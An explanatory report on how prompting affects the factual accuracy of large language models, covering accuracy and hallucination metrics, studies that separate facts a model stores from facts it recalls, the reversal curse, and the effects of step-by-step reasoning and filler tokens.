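# Prompt engineering and factual accuracy in large language models: what it can fix and when instructions make answers less true

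## What prompts are and how factual accuracy is measured

Prompt engineering is the practice of choosing the text given to a large language model to get better answers without changing the model. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. People write prompts to get a certain tone, a certain format or working code. A prompt can also make a model's factual statements true more or less often.

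The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the cycle: the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to predict another. The predictions depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to reduce prediction error. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the probability of the whole response is

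$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x) = p(w_1 \mid x)\cdot p(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots p(w_T \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{T-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given". The weights fix the function $p$, and the prompt appears only to the right of the bar. After the words "Mercury is a", a model may favour "planet". Adding a paragraph about thermometers before those words makes "metal" more likely without changing the weights. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, call prompting the most natural interface for manipulating this conditional distribution. Because software usually picks each token with some randomness, the same prompt can also produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time.

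*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. It lists common parts of a prompt, including a directive (the question or command), solved examples, a required output format, a style, a role for the model to play, and additional information such as a document. It describes prompt engineering as a loop of running the prompt on a set of inputs, evaluating the outputs, and changing the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, defines the aim as content that consistently "meets your requirements". Truth is one of several requirements, and developers often don't state it in the prompt.

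In most products, the user writes only part of the prompt. An airline's chatbot, for example, might begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to discuss only flights and to keep replies under fifty words. OpenAI calls these instructions developer messages and gives them priority over the user's messages.

Commands of this kind work because of a second stage of training. A model trained only to predict text is likely to continue a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, which, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights. In an experiment that Türkoğlu recounts, raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But raters' preference for an answer doesn't prove that it is true, and a model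 trained to carry out requests will tend to carry out bad ones too.

Reasoning models are trained to produce intermediate steps before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for them. OpenAI warns that reasoning models and other models may need different prompts, and that even two versions of one model can respond differently to the same prompt. A finding that a phrase raises accuracy therefore applies to the models tested and may not hold for later ones.

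### Truth, faithfulness and compliance

Three properties of an answer are easy to confuse. An answer is accurate if it is true. It is faithful if it matches the text supplied with the question. It is compliant if it does what the instruction literally asks, whether or not the result is true.

In an invented example, a tourist pastes a museum leaflet into a chatbot and types, "In what year did the lighthouse open? Reply with the year only." The lighthouse opened in 1878, but the leaflet has the misprint 1887.

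| Answer | True? | Matches the leaflet? | Does what the tourist asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1878 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1890 | No | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1878; the leaflet has a misprint. | Yes | No | No |

The sentence about the misprint would help most tourists the most, but it fails two of the three tests, while the bare "1887" passes two even though it is wrong.

Researchers do not consistently use separate terms for these properties, and the word "hallucination" causes most of the confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term first meant text not grounded in the input and later came to cover any fluent false statement. *HalluLens* (2025) limits it to output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, so a model that repeated an outdated fact from its training data would be wrong but not hallucinating. *Loki's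 Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts failure to follow an instruction as a "faithfulness hallucination". By that definition, the sentence about the misprint is a hallucination because the tourist wanted only a year.

The meaning of a hallucination rate depends on how hallucination is defined. The InstructGPT researchers reported a rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3, but as Türkoğlu points out, they were counting additions that the supplied text did not contain. That is a measure of faithfulness, and some of those additions may have been true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness. A reference text can support a claim, contradict it, or not address it. Under the faithfulness criterion, a claim that the reference does not address counts as an error. Under the factual correctness criterion, such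 a claim counts as an error only if it is specific enough to check and human annotators judge it untrue. This second criterion still assumes that the reference is correct, because any claim that contradicts it counts as an error, so the true answer "1878" would be marked wrong.

Fabrication means stating invented content as fact, which makes it a narrower and more useful term than hallucination. "1890" is a fabrication if it came from neither the leaflet nor anything the model learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond with day and month "if you know". In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Every reply followed the requested format and ignored the "if you know"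 condition. The model could have abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown.

Some tests now measure the properties separately. FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark (a standard set of test questions), contains 1,719 tasks in which a model must answer at length from a supplied document. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a panel of three language models judges whether each response is eligible and whether the document supports it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) requires responses to be based on the document and to fit the user's request. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), adds separate scores for answers from the model's weights, answers found with a search tool, and answers about images. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single "factuality" score doesn't show which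 kind of prompt might help.

### Right, wrong and abstained answers

The simplest tests of accuracy use short questions with one indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, and a grading scheme that later work has kept. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A language model grades each reply against the reference answer, marking "Wout Weghorst" as correct, "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted.

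Two rates come out of these three counts:

$$\text{accuracy over all questions} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

$$\text{accuracy over attempted questions} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a model faces the same 100 questions under three different prompts, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, attempted |
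|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40% | 42% |
| Question and an invitation to say "I don't know" | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 67% |
| Question and a relevant document | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 67% |

The invitation to abstain removes 35 wrong answers and adds no right ones. Accuracy over attempted questions rises from 42% to 67%, and someone who saw only that column would conclude that the model knew far more. The document produces the same 67%, but with 20 more questions answered correctly. Inviting the model to abstain can also lead it to withhold right answers. If it had withheld five of its right answers along with 45 of its wrong ones, its accuracy over attempted questions would have risen further, to 78%, while its accuracy over all questions would have fallen to 35%.

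Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A pharmacist would probably make it, but someone playing a pub quiz wouldn't, because a wrong answer there scores the same as no answer. Most benchmarks work like the quiz. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine give no credit for abstaining.

Real models differ in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate over all questions, but over attempted questions its accuracy is only 24%, against 46% for the newer model. Because the comparison is between two models,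 it does not show how much of this difference a prompt alone could produce in a single model.

A third measure is called the "hallucination rate". In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) calculate it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it left unanswered. In the invented example, the question alone scores 92% on this measure, the invitation 33% and the document 75%. The document cut wrong answers from 55 to 30 and added 20 right ones, yet it looks much worse than the invitation because it left fewer questions unanswered. A hallucination rate of 75% means that when the model fails to get a question right, it gives a wrong answer three times in four, not that three quarters of all its answers are false.

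Knowing many facts and admitting ignorance are separate abilities, even in the newest models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. These scores partly reflect the system prompt. In the design that Jackson and colleagues published, it asks for the answer without explanation and says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The same model could well score differently with a different system prompt.

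Grading rules also differ on hedged answers. In SimpleQA, an answer is incorrect if it names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure". AA-Omniscience's grading instructions count a reply as not attempted if it says it doesn't know and then offers two possible names. *HalluScore* (2026) classes a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination. A prompt that makes a model hedge more could therefore improve its score on one test and leave it unchanged on another.

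Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones, which can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false.

### Several attempts at one question

Because sampling involves chance, a single reply is a noisy sign of what a model can do. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw $n$ answers to a question, count the $m$ correct ones, and compute

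$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. The score for a test is the average pass@k over its questions. If a model gives 10 answers to a question and 2 are right, pass@1 is 20%, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%.

The higher figure is of little use to someone who asks once, or who gets five different answers and cannot tell which is right. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to an oracle that picks the best sample. Codex-S, an early programming model, solved 37.7% of a set of coding problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the oracle by choosing the program the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%. Programmers can often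 run tests to find the good sample. For a question about a date or a name, finding the right answer among the samples usually means looking it up, which makes the model largely unnecessary.

Pass@k does show whether a model can produce a right answer at all. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way on factual questions, with up to 100 samples per question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses eight responses per question and separates facts that the model gets right at least once from facts that it gets right every time. One correct answer in eight suggests that the model has stored some relevant information, though it may have guessed if the question has few plausible answers. Researchers therefore distinguish encoding, whether the weights store a fact, from recall, whether the model can produce it when asked.

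An accuracy gap is the difference between a model's rate of correct answers and the rate that a task requires or a better system achieves. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only use what the weights already contain or what its own text supplies. This report covers which accuracy gaps prompts can close within that limit. Because developers train models to follow instructions, it also covers which instructions create new gaps by leading a model to comply at the expense of the truth.

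## Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to recall

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A chatbot asked which famous band made its debut there might name the wrong one for either of two reasons, which an accuracy score doesn't distinguish. Training may have left no usable trace of the fact in the weights. In that case no rewording of the question will help, and the prompt has to contain the answer, for instance in a search result. Or the weights may hold the fact, but the model failed to recall it when given that question. Then a prompt that changes what the model writes before its answer may be enough.

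*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a February 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion, tries to tell the two causes apart. The empty shelves are facts a model never stored, and the lost keys are facts it stored but cannot recall.

### The WikiProfile study

The researchers built the WikiProfile benchmark, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

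Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model reads the article up to Paterson's name (at least 30 words) and then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing name. Four more questions test recall without that passage. Two ask for the bassist, which is the direct order because his name comes later in the article than the band's, and two ask for the band, which is the reverse order. Each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. The remaining four questions repeat those four with multiple-choice answers.

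Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times, both with and without "thinking". Here thinking covers both what reasoning models do by default and intermediate steps that the prompt requests. Another language model compared each response with the reference answer. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Evasive or imprecise responses drop out, so three correct, one incorrect and four evasive responses give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

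For a fact $f$, let $E_f$ be the two encoding questions and $Q_f$ the four recall questions. The definitions are then

$$\text{the model encodes } f \iff g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f,$$

$$\text{the model knows } f \iff g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f.$$

The researchers test encoding only without thinking, since a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table shows how the facts divide among them for GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model.

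| Profile | Encodes the fact? | Knows the fact? | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The last profile is rare. A model that does not store where Oasis first played might infer the venue from the facts that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. The encoding questions could also have missed a fact that the model does store.

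GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models in the study, encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 25–33% of them (26–34% in the study's results section), and with thinking they still fail on 11–12%. In the reasoning models, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but don't know directly, but at most about 20% of those they don't encode. This difference is useful for writing prompts because the encoding test predicts where extra reasoning steps will help. *Thinking to Recall*, by Gekhman and colleagues, found that these steps work partly because related facts in them can help the model recall the answer, though invented facts can mislead it.

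The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing formal with conversational wordings of the question and found no significant effect in any of them after correcting for the number of tests.

Larger models improve mostly by storing more facts. Encoding failures fall from 85% of the facts in the Gemma 3 version with 1 billion weights to 23% in the version with 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. The large model stores many facts that the small model lacks but can't produce them reliably.

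Suppose, using round numbers close to those of the leading models, that a model is asked about 1,000 facts, encodes 960 of them and answers 660 correctly without thinking. Of its 340 errors, 40 (12%) concern facts absent from the weights, and the other 300 concern facts that it encodes but fails to recall. Thinking recovers 180 of those 300 (53% of all errors) and leaves 120 (35%) out of reach. Asking for intermediate steps would therefore raise accuracy from 66% to 84%. Supplying the right document could in principle correct all 340 errors.

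### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common for obscure facts. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking raises recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited storage, and that explanation still partly holds for small models, which have much larger encoding gaps.

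A model can recall some of the documented answers to an obscure question and miss others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) uses 1,094 questions about obscure matters, each with more than one documented answer. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to 97–98% of the questions. Giving every documented answer was much harder, and the best open-weight model with more than a trillion weights did so for 52%. A benchmark with one reference answer per question would not detect most of that shortfall.

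Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

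The same researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though any correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Models could infer "B is A" when the prompt itself contained "A is B", but not when "A is B" appeared only in their training data.

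Researchers first treated the reversal curse as a failure of learning and tried to fix it through training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both its original order and reversed, keeping names intact in the reversed version.

Calderon and colleagues reinterpret models' difficulty with reverse questions as a failure of recall. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 answers 82.9% correctly when asked in the direct order and 74.0% in reverse. Thinking narrows this gap from 9 points to 2. When the questions are multiple-choice, reverse ones are easier than direct ones for nine of the thirteen models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to produce it.

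The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks because a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can go from the band to its bassist, in the order of the article, without a stored link from Paterson to the band. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In models whose training had reduced the curse, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests two separate entries rather than one fact that can be recalled in either direction. Unlike facts about invented celebrities, real facts may also appear in the opposite order on other web pages, so GPT-5's 74% doesn't contradict the near-zero scores of 2023. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), it is still an open question whether word order causes the failures or whether models don't learn that relations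 such as "father" and "son" are inverses.

The dispute matters less for prompting, because on either account, putting candidate names in the text should help. The model can then check each name in the order in which it learned the fact.

### Hidden knowledge

WikiProfile judges a model only by its replies. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also examined the computation behind them. They collected correct and incorrect answers to a question, gave each answer a score, and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one:

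$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order}}{\text{number of all such pairs}}.$$

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to text. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers clearly better than any external score does.

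One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities for generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, so $K_q$ was 0.375, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

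Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal score exceeded the best external score by an average of 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Pass@k can therefore miss facts even when the weights hold a lot of information about them.

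But a probe can recognise an answer that no prompt elicits. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer by hand wherever the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the size of the gap in today's leading models is uncertain.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer as a hint and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token.

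Part of that effect could be guesswork. If the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", Paris is a good guess even for someone who never learned the fact. The researchers therefore compared correct starts with incorrect ones of the same type and similar probability, such as "L" for London. The four models tested this way changed their answers about equally often after either start. They continued the correct start with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, against the 50% expected by chance, which is a real but modest sign of stored information. Supplying the first character is also little help to someone who doesn't know the answer. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, accuracy improved little, because the model usually preferred its own wrong start.

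Training can make facts easier or harder for a model to recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct answers and raised recall of facts outside the training set by about 27% in relative terms, though not on SimpleQA. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model further for a specialist field cut its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. The multiple-choice questions were not the ones in TriviaQA, however, so the steady scores don't prove that the model still stored the facts it could no longer produce.

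### What 95–98% leaves out

The WikiProfile definitions widen the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes just one of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even with no difference between storage and recall. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but not trivial. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encodes and all four questions for about 65%. Someone who asks one plain question in the direct order will see fewer recall failures than the headline figure suggests.

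The researchers also inferred encoding from the models' behaviour, and some correct completions may be guesses, since a passage about a band narrows the possible names of its bassist. They tried to exclude guessable answers, and encoding stayed nearly complete in the leading models even when they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though a model could still consistently infer some answers from the passage.

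The choice of facts is a more serious limit. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they select training text. The researchers also checked their questions with a web search and discarded a fact if the search gave several answers to any of its questions. This removes ambiguous questions, but it probably favours well-documented facts. Only 2,150 of 5,000 candidates remained after the whole process. The researchers counted GPT-5-mini with thinking as knowing 67% of them. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini, apparently the same model, scored 22% on SimpleQA, partly because it abstained on about half of those questions.

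Models also fail to answer many specialist questions. AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, covers 42 topics in six professional and academic domains. On the original version, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed at the time, 57%. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The test doesn't measure encoding, so its results don't show whether the facts GPT-5.5 failed to give are absent from its weights or just hard for it to recall.

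A model cannot have stored an event that happened after its training data ended, or a private price list or patient's record that was never in that data. WikiProfile includes only facts that stay true over time, which rules out questions such as who holds an office now, and the study doesn't report results by date. One question asks which institution received a fossil called Apex on loan in December 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that the loan took place in 2022 and did not answer the question. The cause of that error is unclear.

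The earlier calculation gives a very different result when the model lacks most of the facts. In the table's second set of 1,000 facts, which is also illustrative, the model encodes only 400 but recalls those at the same rates as before.

| Outcome | Wikipedia-like facts | Obscure specialist facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without thinking | 660 | 275 |
| Wrong, absent from the weights | 40 | 600 |
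| Wrong, recoverable with thinking | 180 | 75 |
| Wrong, still unreachable | 120 | 50 |

Thinking corrects more than half of the errors in the Wikipedia-like set but only 75 of 725 in the specialist set, where most questions need a document that contains the answer. An organisation could run the same tests on its own documents to find out which set its questions resemble. Calderon and colleagues automated nearly all of the test construction so that others could apply it to specialist text, and they estimate that a full WikiProfile run on a leading model costs about $500.

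## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It began as a way to improve arithmetic. Reasoning can also help models recall names and dates, though its value there is less obvious because people don't work out such facts in steps. In the WikiProfile study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models stored but did not recall directly.

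### How written steps change an answer

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a word problem at once, all the arithmetic must fit into the computation for the first token of the answer. If it writes a step first, that step becomes part of the text from which it predicts everything afterwards. When a model given the prompt $x$ writes steps $c$ before its answer $a$, the probability of that answer is

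$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, c).$$

The reasoning steps a model writes can make the right answer more or less probable, depending on whether they are useful or misleading. The model generates these steps with the same weights it uses to generate the answer.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples in the prompt. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only a final answer, the model answered 27. When the example showed the arithmetic, the model calculated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6, and gave the correct answer, 9. Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

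Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On problems that took a single operation, even the large models gained very little or lost accuracy.

The researchers also tried putting the steps after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Asking for the answer before the explanation therefore probably loses the benefit, unless the model has already reasoned before it replies. In another variant, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, one for each character of the equation it needed. That didn't help either, so Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone could not explain the gains, though later models have complicated that conclusion.

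Writing new examples for every task takes a lot of work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general instruction from Kojima and colleagues that works without examples: "Let's think step by step."

### Which tasks benefit

The instruction soon became standard advice for all kinds of questions. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked where it had helped. Out of 4,642 conference papers, they found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as working out which way up a coin lies after several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1% without it.

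Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day.

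The researchers then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model first turned a word problem into a short Python program. It then stated the result immediately, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, most of the improvement came from working through the program rather than from having it. Using the interpreter was usually more accurate than either of the other two methods. If a model can run code, letting it do so reduces arithmetic errors more than asking for written steps.

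The average gain of 0.7 points on other tasks doesn't settle whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model recall facts. Most of the datasets were multiple choice, where a model can pick the right answer from the options without having to recall it. Sprague and colleagues also did this work in 2024, before reasoning models became common.

### A sentence in the prompt and a mode learned in training

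In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction on newer models. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per condition. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another said "Think step by step," and a third had no added instruction.

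Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. But answers became more variable. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy but make it less consistent. Suppose a model answering directly gets an easy question right in all 25 trials and a hard one in none. When it writes out its steps, it gets the easy one right 23 times and the hard one 12 times. Its average goes from 50% to 70%, but it no longer gets either question right every time. Someone who needs a routine task done correctly on every run would be worse off.

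Comparing against the direct prompt, which demands an immediate answer, also makes the gain look larger than it would be for most users. Many of the models wrote some steps even without an instruction. For those models, removing the demand for an immediate answer may help as much as asking for steps.

The reasoning models gained less, probably because they already reason without being asked. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by 2.9 and 3.1 points, while Gemini Flash 2.5 lost 3.3, and the step-by-step prompt made responses take 20–80% longer. These models are old, but according to *Exstill* (2026), every frontier model now reasons.

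A reasoning mode differs from a sentence in the prompt because it comes from training, which changes the model's weights. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers. The software then turns the mode on with a special marker or instruction, and often lets the user choose how much effort the model uses. *Exstill* reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. Asking such a model for steps may even hinder it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that the request can conflict with reasoning patterns a specialised model has already learned.

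*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) measured both effects on factual questions. It tested four reasoning models on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google searches), and on mathematics problems from the MATH test. Each pair of scores below shows the model's result with its default reasoning, then its result when the prompt also said "think step-by-step".

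| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2% | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1% | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5% | 57.0% → 58.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the phrase added 1.1 and 1.3 points of recall and did not help with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that training had already taught these models to reason well about mathematics but not about their stored facts. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because GPT-5.2 gained more on MATH than on either factual test, and only Olmo's decline on MATH, out of three, was statistically significant.

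Turning on a model's reasoning mode matters far more than adding a phrase that asks for step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning suppressed, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on TriviaQA, about 15 points lower than with it on. When Ma and Hewitt rewarded the model for correct trivia answers, its TriviaQA score rose by another 9.9 points without the phrase, but its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

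### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues asked why reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the same weights answered in both modes. They tested each model on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of $k$.

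The gains from reasoning don't seem to come from breaking a question into parts. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified require only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that the more complex ones gained more.

They then tested whether the extra computation helps by itself, an idea known as the computational buffer. They replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces, the text it writes before its answer, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer after this meaningless text. Accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with reasoning switched off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

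Some of that rise could come from the mode itself, if training made the model better at answering with reasoning on. As a control, the researchers used "Let me think." only once, with reasoning still on. Repeating the phrase consistently did better, which suggests that the extra computation helps. Asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly said 2019 with reasoning off and was also wrong with the single phrase. With the phrase repeated many times, it correctly said 2018.

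In 2022, adding dots did not help PaLM, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either. Some newer models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Several models gained nothing, and on generated arithmetic, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%. Repeating the problem ten times in the prompt instead raised that score from 53% to 68%, and repetition was generally more reliable than filler.

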